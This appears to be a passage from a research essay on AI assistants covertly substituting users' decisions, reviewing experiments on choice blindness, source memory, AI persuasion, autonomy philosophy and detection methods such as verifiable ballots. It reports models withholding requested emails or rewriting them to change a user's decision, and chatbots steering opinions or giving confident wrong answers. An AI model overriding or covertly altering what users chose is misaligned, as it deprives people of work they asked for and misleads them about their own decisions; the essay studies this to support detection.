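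For 60 of the participants, the assistant drafted a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it as they had asked. The chat showed the full text but did not mark the change. Forty-five people (75%) sent the letter, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. In a comparison group of 60 who received the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it. A company that measured its assistant by completed tasks would therefore have missed the problem, because it would have counted 52 letters from the first group and 53 from the comparison group.

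People who received the wrong letter didn't feel that the assistant had resisted them. They rated how far it had questioned their decision at 2.57 out of 7, compared with 2.52 among those who got the right letter. For other participants, the assistant openly challenged the decision before drafting anything. Between 47% and 60% of them sent a letter, depending on how it worded the challenge, and every letter they sent was a cancellation.

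It isn't clear how many of the 45 had missed the change, because Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent the letter. Eleven said they still wanted to cancel, which contradicts the letter they had just approved. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend. Some of them may have read the draft and liked the idea, while others may have inferred their preference from the letter they had sent. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since 43% of the people who got the right letter also ended up preferring to suspend. The original decision can't have been very firm, given how many people changed their minds and that the money was imaginary.

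This was a substituted decision, but it was less hidden than Ruth's because the participants had the wrong letter in front of them when they approved it. Ruth saw nothing until after the assistant had submitted her vote.

Yang tested whether six real models would do this without a script. In the scenario, the model spends ten turns helping a founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decides to keep it private and asks for an email telling the board. Only nine of the 90 responses did what the founder asked. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or a delay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15 of its runs, and GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of its 15.

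The earlier conversation seems to cause the interference. In another scenario, a manager who had removed an employee and defended that decision at length suddenly asked for a letter offering the job back, or the reverse. When Yang sent the same requests to five of the models without the earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. After the long conversation, the six models often withheld the document, and 36% of the documents they did deliver contained changes that nobody had requested. Most of these changes added apologies or softened the wording without altering the decision. Yang built the scenarios to produce a conflict between past and present wishes, so the rates would be much too high for ordinary requests. Some of the 118 public reports that Yang gathered describe assistants already in use refusing or rewriting what users had asked for, but a search for such accounts can't show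 how often assistants go beyond what users have authorised.

Getting something other than what they chose can change what people want, even if nobody hides the mismatch. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chose between a human and an AI for emotional support, and some received the one they hadn't chosen. Using the AI made people more willing to choose it later, whether or not they had wanted it at first. Because the mismatch was open, this change didn't depend on a false belief about what they had chosen. If Ruth's assistant kept buying a different coffee and telling her so, she might come to like that coffee just from drinking it.

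### Forgetting whose idea it was

To dispute a record, Ruth has to remember what she contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of source memory about a week after people had worked with a chatbot, close to the eight days Ruth waits for her digest.

The 184 participants, from Britain and the United States, listed five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had to copy half the ideas and half the sentences from a chatbot, and they wrote the rest alone. A week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they had to say whether the idea and the wording were entirely their own or came with help from the AI.

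| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly identified its source less than half the time, and they usually said the idea was their own.

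This may be because participants saw the sentence again during the test but not the idea, so anyone who had forgotten the idea's source had to infer it from the sentence. Someone who always assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would be right whenever both came from the same source and wrong whenever they didn't. The participants did better than that, but their errors showed the same bias, and 58% said the writing style could help them decide.

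Participants were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for the chatbot's ideas that they had put in their own words, and 85 for work that was entirely theirs. They also said they had worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems they had met the week before. A false entry in Ruth's digest might therefore feel familiar just because she remembers thinking about the pay plan.

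Forty short ideas from a single session are much easier to mix up than a vote, and people may remember the source better when they haven't copied and pasted text under instructions. Still, suppose the assistant had remarked in passing that companies must pay well to keep good people, and Ruth had put that into her own words. A week later she could easily believe she had thought of it. This could happen without anyone swapping anything, in a note she had written entirely herself.

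People are less confused about who wrote a text while they are working on it, but they don't always tell others about the AI's part. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had written for them, yet they held back from publicly declaring the AI as its author. This was true whether or not the text was tailored to them. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs. A person's name on a message is therefore weak evidence that they feel they wrote it. The name could also mislead them later, if they have forgotten the AI's part.

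### Steering people who haven't decided

In most of the research on AI and human choices, the AI acts before the person has made up their mind. Writing assistants, for example, can change what people think about as they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with an AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

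Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two more experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since run, using autocomplete. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some of them saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list beforehand had a weaker effect.

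About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This is hard to explain if people simply infer their views from what they have written, although these participants may have put the AI's arguments in their own words. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about topics such as fracking or the death penalty. Those who used a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone didn't.

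People can also adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly made give confident wrong answers to some of the puzzles.

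Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people who worked alone in the first experiment solved about 46% of the puzzles. With a chatbot available, people solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers roughly 80% of the time. Accuracy would presumably have dropped further if people had opened the chat for every puzzle instead of just over half. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

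A puzzle has a correct answer, so it is often sensible to ask a system that usually gets it right. The participants had made no decision for the chatbot to replace, so it steered them at their own request. It is much less obvious that Ruth should defer to an assistant about what a chief executive deserves to earn.

### Pushing investors towards the worse fund

Financial choices are useful for measuring the harm from steering, because researchers can design a choice in which one option is worse for everybody. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered investors two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. For a contribution of *x*, the final value is proportional to

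A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91

B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

Whatever the index did, an investor contributing 45 units at a time would do better with A (39.1 against 37.8), and one contributing 100 would do better with B (91.2 against 89.2). The two are equal at about 67. Investors fixed their contributions before they saw the exact fees, so there was always a right answer, but finding it took some arithmetic.

Some investors then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. Others talked to another participant who would earn a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each adviser.

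| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The same chatbot could help people avoid a mistake or persuade them to make one. It was more persuasive than the human advisers, though the gap was smaller for a small group who worked as financial advisers.

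The choice affected people's pay, which makes it slightly more realistic than a choice between imaginary pensions. If the index had grown at its expected rate, the investor contributing 45 units would have lost about four pence by choosing the worse fund. A person with four pence at stake has little reason to check a chatbot's arithmetic. The same fees on a real retirement fund would cost far more, and it is unknown how many people would check the arithmetic then.

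An AI's advice can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people worked alone and others saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there.

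Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of absent themes that they wrongly accept, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations. A lower *c* means that the person says yes more easily. A recommendation by itself lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Take someone who would accept 50% of the real themes and 10% of the absent ones. If her threshold fell by 0.34 and she were no better at telling them apart, she would accept about 63% and 17%.

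People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold. So if Ruth's assistant recommended a vote and explained why, she might approve it on less evidence than she would otherwise want, even if she knew a lot about executive pay.

### Whether it helps to know

Most of the people who wrote with biased autocomplete thought it was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. This is to be expected. An average shift of half a point could mean that half of them moved by one point and the rest didn't move at all. A person who has moved by one point can't observe the opinion she would have formed without the suggestions. She can only examine her present opinion and her reasons for it, which may seem good to her.

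Williams-Ceci and her colleagues therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately after. Opinions shifted just as far in both groups. In the version of the fund experiment with the bank's chatbot, investors knew that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. This made no detectable difference either. However, Greubel and colleagues hadn't told them which fund earned the bonus, so the investors had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which way to correct their choice.

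Combining payment with immediate feedback worked better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants, but still followed more than half. They received the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Ruth would find such feedback hard to get, because nobody can tell her right after a vote that her opinion of the pay plan was wrong.

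These results suggest that adding a notice to the screen is unlikely to protect people, though they don't show that every warning fails. Ruth could act on a message such as "this suggestion leaves out the main argument against the plan" if it appeared with the suggestion, but a general statement that the assistant may be biased gives her almost nothing to act on.

### Real conversations, and the missing experiment

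Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret, because nobody controls what the AI says or knows what the person would otherwise have decided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with language models. It distinguishes between distortions of a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions. An AI distorts someone's beliefs about reality, for example, by confirming a conspiracy theory or false medical information.

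This is a useful way to classify steering, and it covers a wider range of situations than puzzles and fund fees do. But a transcript contains only what the person and the AI wrote to each other. If Ruth told her assistant to vote against the plan, and it replied that it had but then voted for it, nothing in the transcript would look wrong.

No study has followed people through months of working closely with an AI that swapped decisions they cared about. Wu's annotators encountered four swaps in one sitting, in text they had no stake in. Yang's participants spent about 16 minutes on a story that spanned more than 16 days and involved imaginary money. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory after a week but altered nothing. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so they can't show whether the effects of suggestions would add up over months or whether people would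 learn to ignore them.

The missing experiment would be hard to run ethically, because researchers would have to alter people's real votes, savings or messages without telling them at the time. A company whose assistant had made such changes by accident would already have some of the evidence if it had kept its customers' original instructions.

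## Whether endorsing a swapped decision makes it one's own

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant did keep her original instruction, and an employee discovers that she pressed "against". He also finds her note about paying well to keep good people. He calls Ruth and asks what she thinks of the pay plan, without mentioning the button. She defends it sincerely and at length. He now has to decide whether anything needs correcting.

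Ruth may well hold the opinion by now, since people adopt opinions after the event for many reasons. The vote is harder to make hers, because no decision of hers led to it. She could approve it now, much as a client can ratify a contract that an agent signed without permission. But in law a client generally has to know the material facts before ratifying, and Ruth doesn't know that she voted the other way. So the employee should at least tell her. Philosophers disagree much more about whether the opinion is hers.

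### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gave an influential argument that endorsement is enough. He pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, wanting to have some and to be rid of others. He used the term "second-order volition" for a person's wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

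Frankfurt compared an unwilling drug addict with a willing one whose craving is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to win. When the craving wins instead, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt concluded that the willing addict has made the craving his own and takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have resisted it.

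Ruth seems to be in a similar position. Suppose she now wants the pay plan to succeed, is glad that she cares about keeping good managers, wants that concern to guide her votes, and feels no conflict about any of this. Frankfurt's account doesn't depend on where the desire came from. In a footnote, he considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted, and held that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

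The best argument for this view is that all desires have outside causes. Ruth's original dislike of high executive pay may have come from her father or a newspaper. If an outside cause were enough to make a desire not her own, she would have no desires of her own. But she can decide which of her desires to stand by.

The swap experiments don't show the kind of endorsement that Frankfurt's account requires. A participant who says she likes a woman's smile has expressed a preference, but nobody asked her whether she wanted that preference to guide her. She may have had such a second-order volition anyway, since Frankfurt allowed that people can act in line with one without thinking about it.

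His account also concerns the desire that moves a person to act. Ruth's finger moved because she wanted to stop the plan. So her later endorsement can at most make the new opinion and any future votes that come from it hers, but it can't make the old vote hers.

Frankfurt later described full endorsement as "wholeheartedness". Kirkeby-Hinrup (2015), in *How choice blindness vindicates wholeheartedness*, suggests that choice blindness doesn't extend to wholehearted choices. If he is right, a successful swap is a sign that the person wasn't wholehearted about the original choice, and losing that choice is less of a threat to their freedom.

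The evidence only partly supports this. People catch more swaps when they feel strongly, but participants in the Swedish moral survey missed some reversals of even their most extreme answers. Kirkeby-Hinrup could reply that a person can mark the end of a scale without being wholehearted. He would then need to measure wholeheartedness without relying on whether the swap worked, or his claim would be true by definition. Gåvertsson (2016) acknowledges in *Response to Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup* that the notion is difficult to test.

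Gåvertsson prefers accounts on which a desire is authentic if it fits well with the rest of a person's character. He argues that these accounts also explain why people justify swapped choices, because they are trying to reconcile what they believe they chose with everything else they want. The employee can therefore check whether Ruth's support for the plan fits her character, as well as whether it is sincere. If she has spent years signing petitions against large bonuses, it fits badly. However, people can also restore the fit by revising their other opinions, and after enough swaps Ruth might regret the petitions.

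### How the opinion got there

Other philosophers think a person's present state of mind can't settle whether a decision is their own. Alfred Mele argued this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who study Ann and then, without Beth's knowledge, give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. When Beth reflects on her new life, she endorses it completely.

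Mele concluded that Ann governs herself in this part of her life and Beth doesn't, even though the same values now drive them both. If that is correct, Frankfurt's test gives the wrong answer about Beth, and so would any other test that ignores how a person came to have her values.

Ruth's position differs somewhat from Beth's. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to reflect on her values and gave her new ones that she couldn't easily shed. The assistant showed Ruth a false record and left her to reason about it. Opinions that come from an accepted swap also seem fairly easy to shed, since fewer than half of such opinions in the political experiments were still on the opposite side a week later.

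The deception still counts against the opinion being hers. One of the conditions that Mele thought would together be enough for autonomy is having beliefs that allow informed deliberation. Ruth deliberated, but she started from the false belief that she had already judged the plan fair.

John Christman proposed a test that takes history into account without disqualifying everything people learned from their parents. In a 1991 article, he asked whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if they had paid attention to the process. When considering this, the person must be reasonably rational, not deceiving themselves, and free of influences that prevent reflection. In later work, he asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude after reflecting on how it came about.

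These two versions can lead to different conclusions about a debriefed participant. For example, someone in the park might oppose large-scale monitoring of e-mail, then defend it after the experimenter reverses the statement. The experimenter then shows her how the slip came away from the page.

If she immediately says that she never believed in monitoring, the swapped opinion fails both versions. Suppose instead she says that the trick was sneaky, but that her own arguments convinced her and still do. She objects to what the experimenter did but doesn't feel alienated from the opinion, so it passes the later version. It probably fails the earlier one, because if she had seen the slip come away, she would almost certainly have corrected the answer before arguing for it, as people who noticed a reversal generally did.

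We can't tell from the experiments covered so far which reaction is more common, because the researchers recorded people's surprise at the trick but not whether they wanted to keep their new opinions. When Taya and colleagues retested participants after debriefing them, the participants no longer had the swapped preferences, but they may have lost them without disowning them.

A more serious problem with the later version is that the swap has already changed the person who applies it. If a long series of swaps had won Ruth over to generous pay, she would judge how she came to her opinion by her new standards, and might be grateful for the swaps. Christman could answer that the swaps had distorted her reflection, so her approval doesn't count. But then someone other than Ruth has to decide when her reflection is distorted, even though the test was supposed to depend on her judgement.

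It may be more useful to ask what her support for the plan depends on. If she thinks "I voted for it, so I must have had good reasons", her support should disappear when the employee tells her the truth. If she thinks good managers leave when they are underpaid, learning the truth makes that argument no stronger or weaker. If she reconsiders the argument, knowing about the swap, and still supports the plan, it would be hard to deny that the opinion is now hers. Until somebody tells her about the swap, she probably can't say which of the two thoughts her support depends on.

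### What the person is wrong about

Whether Ruth is mistaken about herself is a separate question. In a 2021 article, the philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett ask whether choice blindness is a form of self-ignorance. They first distinguish it from the usual kind of confabulation, in which people know what they chose but are wrong about why.

They then describe two ways to interpret a successful swap. In their example, Helena buys a blue dress because it is brighter than a grey one, but the shop assistant puts the grey one in her bag. At home, Helena tells her flatmate that she chose the grey dress because it is more elegant. On the "choice error" interpretation, she is wrong about what her choice is and credits herself with a preference she doesn't have. On the "choice change" interpretation, she now prefers the grey dress. She describes her present preference correctly but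 doesn't realise that it has changed, or why.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think choice change is the better interpretation in at least some cases. They argue that it is reasonable to believe people who sincerely state a preference and can defend it, and that people's later choices often match what they said after the swap. If they are right, choice blindness shows that preferences are unstable, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that people can't identify the preferences they have.

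The second argument works for only some of the swaps. Many participants who missed a swap between faces later went back to their original choice, so their preference either hadn't changed or had changed only briefly. Neither interpretation fits people who noticed a swap and explained the wrong picture anyway.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett note that people also tend to explain swapped choices in the past tense. "I chose her because she had dark hair" is false even if the speaker has come to prefer dark hair. Likewise, Ruth could be right that she supports the pay plan but wrong that she voted for it. Her phone call with the employee is decent evidence that she supports the plan but very poor evidence that she voted for it.

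Peter Carruthers's account of self-knowledge explains why she might sound equally sure of both. He argues that people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions, and work out what they think by interpreting their behaviour, circumstances and the words that run through their heads, with the same ability they use to interpret others. He describes this as "turning our mindreading capacities upon ourselves" (quoted in Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015, *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*).

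If Carruthers is right, Ruth interpreted the evidence in her digest the same way she always interprets evidence about herself, but the evidence was false. Her sincerity then shows only that she isn't lying. His view also implies that a company supplying much of the evidence about what Ruth has done can influence what she believes about herself without arguing with her.

The account has strong critics, but one can accept this point without accepting all of it. Even someone with excellent direct knowledge of her present opinions has to rely on memory and records to know how she voted last week.

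### Living up to one's reasons

Strijbos and de Bruin think that self-knowledge involves more than interpretation. When people say what they believe or prefer, they also commit themselves to behaving accordingly, and they may try to keep that commitment. Philosophers call this "mindshaping" because it helps form the attitude they are describing.

Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment who picks a pair of stockings because of its position but says she likes the knit. Afterwards she buys only that knit and recommends it to friends. She was wrong about what caused her choice, but they suggest that she has made her stated preference true and has earned the right to speak for herself about it from then on.

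In their view, making up one's mind isn't enough. They describe a parent who sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually the parent's spouse stops listening to these conclusions and wants to see some change in the habits behind the long hours. People therefore earn authority over their own minds partly by noticing what sways them and taking precautions.

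This is probably the best argument that Ruth's opinion has become her own. If she starts reading about executive pay, argues for the plan with friends and votes for similar plans, her note will describe her accurately, however it began.

But the shopper did pick those stockings, while Ruth never voted for the plan, and nothing she does later can make it true that she did. Mindshaping also requires the person to do the shaping herself. Suppose the assistant reads Ruth's note, concludes that she favours generous pay and votes that way on her behalf for the next five years. Her voting record would match what she wrote, but she would have done nothing to make it match. To know whether she had lived up to her reasons, we would need to look at what she did herself.

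### When the record is part of the mind

A defender of merging might object that this draws too sharp a line between Ruth and her assistant. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that parts of the world outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They thought the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, and concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street "even before consulting his notebook" (reprinted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*).

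They didn't want to count every book or telephone directory as part of somebody's mind, so they listed four features of Otto's notebook:

- He relies on it constantly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

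Ruth's digest could easily meet the first three conditions after a year or two. The false vote fails the fourth, because she never endorsed "for" before it entered the record. But Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the fourth was necessary, partly because a person might acquire beliefs through tampering with their memory.

Without the fourth condition, we would have to say that Ruth believed she had voted for the plan as soon as the assistant stored the wrong answer, a week before she opened the digest, even though she remembered voting against it. It seems much more natural to say that she had a true memory and a false record. This is a good reason to keep the fourth condition, at least for records of a person's own decisions.

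Automatic endorsement raises a different difficulty, because the closer a tool comes to being part of someone's mind, the less they check it. If Otto checked every address with a passer-by, his notebook would be a source he consults and not part of his memory. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly describes one kind of trust as an attitude in which people stop questioning whether a person or thing is doing its job.

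Ordinary memory works this way too. Inga doesn't verify the museum's address before setting off, and nobody thinks this makes her memory any less hers. Her memory can be wrong, but no company can edit it overnight or gain from her going to another museum. Otto's notebook falls between Inga's memory and Ruth's digest. Somebody could forge an entry in the notebook, but they would have to get hold of it and imitate his handwriting, whereas entries in the digest are in the same typeface whoever wrote them.

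Some philosophers are less worried, because people tend to stop relying on a tool once it proves unreliable. This protects them only from mistakes they can notice. If Otto's notebook has the wrong street, he goes there and finds no museum. If Ruth's digest contains a false vote, nothing she sees later contradicts it, so she can go on trusting the digest however many such errors it contains.

A person can trust a record and still check it sometimes. Inga could check her memory against a map once a month and trust it the rest of the time. But the map has to be separate from her memory, and if Ruth's assistant keeps all her records, Ruth has nothing separate to check them against.

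### Who is in charge

Frankfurt's willing addict owns his desire for the drug without controlling it. Frankfurt held that this man takes the drug of his own free will, but that his will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to.

An assistant could put Ruth in a similar position. Suppose it files "for" on every pay plan, whichever button she presses, and she has come to approve of every plan. She is content with the results and can defend each of them. But if she changed her mind tomorrow, the votes would stay the same. For her goals to be in charge, the votes would have to change when her decisions did, and her endorsement can't show that they would. (This holds even if Wegner was right to doubt that conscious intentions cause actions, since the votes should still depend on whatever in Ruth makes her press the button.)

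The same goes for the proposals to merge people with AI. Altman's "one team" and Musk's idea of faster machines serving the human will could both produce millions of people who sincerely approve of what their systems do for them, but so could a system that replaced people's decisions with its own and was good at making them look reasonable.

Shared involvement doesn't settle who is to blame either. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand part of their work to an AI enhancement remain responsible for mistakes in what they publish, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with its designers. That seems fair when researchers can check the work before they put their names to it. Ruth had no chance to check her vote first, and her later defence of it doesn't excuse the company.

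Ruth's endorsement is still weak evidence that a record is accurate. Wu's annotators let 91% of swaps pass. If people accepted every genuine record and 91% of false ones, they would be about 1.1 times as likely to accept a genuine record as a false one. Participants in the moral survey let 59% of reversals pass at the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.7 on the same assumption. So when Ruth accepts a record of something she has firm opinions about, the company learns a little about whether the record is accurate.

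Those figures come from people whose opinions nobody had yet changed. If repeated swaps changed Ruth's preferences to match the assistant's, she would accept its substituted votes as readily as her own, and the ratio would fall to 1.

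## Ways to catch a substituted decision

Ruth doesn't need to catch every substituted decision to find out that her assistant is unreliable. She needs to catch one and recognise it for what it is. If she notices each swap independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* swaps all get past her is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Wu's 50 annotators were given four swaps each and objected to 9% of the swaps overall. With *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 4, the formula gives a 69% chance that an annotator objects to none, so about 34 annotators should have objected to none and about 16 should have made all the objections. In fact, 39 objected to none, and the other 11 made all 18 objections. If objections were random, so few people would make all 18 less than 1% of the time.

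So detection was probably clustered. Some annotators may have been more observant than others, or catching one swap may have made them more alert to the rest. The table shows how many people would still not have objected to any swap after more swaps. In the middle column, everyone has a 6% chance of catching each swap until their first catch. In the last column, four people in five catch 2% of swaps and the rest catch 37%.

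| Swaps | Everyone catches 9% | 6% until the first catch | Most catch 2%, some 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% | 53% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 4% | 29% |

The last two columns fit Wu's count about equally well, and four swaps per person are too few to tell which is more accurate. At 73 substituted decisions a year, Ruth would reach her fiftieth after about eight months. If she is one of the less observant people in the last column, there is more than a one in three chance that she will have caught none of them by then.

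Even when she does catch one, she may think it was her own mistake. A company can do better by counting its customers' corrections. Suppose 10,000 customers each make 200 decisions a day and correct the 1% they got wrong themselves. That makes 20,000 corrections a day, and a new fault affecting one decision in a thousand could add up to 2,000 more. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than a few hundred. But if the fault had been there from the start, the company would think the higher total was normal.

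### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that swaps can happen. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested this with 119 people, nearly all students. Participants watched four films of minor crimes and tried to pick each culprit from a set of photographs. Two days later they had to justify their choices as if to a judge. For two of the four culprits, the researchers showed them a face they had not chosen.

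One group first read that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures". A second group read the same sentence only after giving their reasons, and a third read a longer explanation at that point. The rest got no warning.

Participants objected to 18.9% of the swaps at once and had identified 60.9% by the end of a final questionnaire. None of the warnings raised the total, but people warned in advance objected sooner. Based on the published odds, they caught about 31% of swaps at once, compared with about 19% in the group that got no warning, a difference that could be chance. Two other groups read a warning only after giving their reasons, so they served as extra control groups for immediate objections. Each caught about 14% at once, and the three unwarned groups together caught roughly 15%.

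An advance warning therefore probably helps people speak up in time. It is harder to judge whether it helps them catch more in the end, because the questionnaire told everyone that the researchers had altered some people's choices, a stronger warning than any of the others. For Ruth, speed could matter more than the total, since an objection is much more useful before the company counts the votes than in the autumn. But a notice above every digest would probably lose its effect, as the hints about unreliable experimenters did after a few trials.

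The experiment also suggests that a drop in confidence may be a simple warning sign. Participants' average confidence in their choice fell from 69% to 44% after they saw a wrong face, but only from 71% to 66% after they saw the right one. The larger drop includes people who had objected, so it doesn't prove that those who didn't object had doubts. Still, a digest could include a question about how sure Ruth is of each important vote, so that her answer can be compared with the one she gave when she pressed the button.

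The odds of catching a swap were 1.9 times higher when a participant had originally picked nobody and the researchers presented a face as their choice. Ruth would probably notice a vote at a company she had never voted on sooner than a reversed vote at one where she had voted.

### Reasons written before the outcome

Ruth wrote her note after reading the false record, so she explained the recorded vote instead of the one she had cast. If she had written down her reason when she pressed "against", she would have said that the plan was too generous, and anyone who later compared that with a vote "for" would have seen the conflict. An error can reverse a one-word vote without leaving a trace, but written reasons would still conflict with the changed vote unless they were rewritten too.

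People caught 80% of swaps in the guided interviews, which suggests that going over a choice early also helps people notice a mismatch themselves. But an interviewer helped those participants, and a box on a screen may help much less.

The reasons also have to be specific, because many that Wu's annotators gave would have fitted either answer. An assistant could ask Ruth what is wrong with the plan, a question that is harder to answer with reasons that would equally support the plan. The assistant shouldn't offer to draft her answer or be the only system that stores it.

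Few people would write 200 such sentences a day, so this remedy is practical only for important decisions such as votes and contracts. Explaining a real choice also tends to strengthen the preference behind it. This protects Ruth against a later swap, but it would equally entrench an opinion that the assistant had steered her towards.

### A record the assistant cannot edit

Election officials already face the problem of substituted decisions. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints a voter's choices on a paper ballot. If it is faulty or somebody has tampered with it, it can show one candidate on the screen and print another. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) describes experiments with paperless voting machines that changed people's choices on the summary screen. Between a third and a half of the voters noticed.

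People catch changes much better when they have something to compare the printout with. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) gave 64 people a written list of candidates to vote for, let them keep it, and told them to mark any place where the printed ballot differed from how they had voted. Participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests. The researchers report this as 99.8% accuracy, which slightly overstates how well people caught changes, because most of the contests were unaltered. Based on the experiment's design, about 224 were altered, and participants missed three of those, a detection rate of nearly 99%.

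The difference depends partly on whether people look at all. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) argues that earlier studies counted all voters, including those who never reviewed their ballot. Kortum and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which 76% of the people who inspected their printout caught the changes.

Checking takes time. People needed an average of 57 seconds to check a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes for one with 40. At the longer ballot's rate of under six seconds per contest, Ruth would spend about 19 minutes a day checking her 200 decisions. She might check her votes, but she probably wouldn't check every packet of dishwasher tablets she buys.

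Participants in the ballot experiment were also copying names from a list. Ruth has no such list, but her phone could make one by logging each button press before the assistant receives it. The phone could send a copy of the log to an account that the assistant can read but not change. A short program could then compare the log with the submitted vote, without relying on her memory or attention.

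The log would contain what she pressed, including her slips. It would also be much harder to make for a brain implant, because the user presses nothing. The earliest record would be the raw signal, which nobody can read without a decoder.

Wallach also points out that some ballot-marking devices print a barcode for the counting machine next to the text for the voter, who can check only the text. Ruth has the same problem if the assistant shows her a confirmation in English but sends the company a code she can't read. She would be better off getting her confirmation directly from the company rather than through the assistant.

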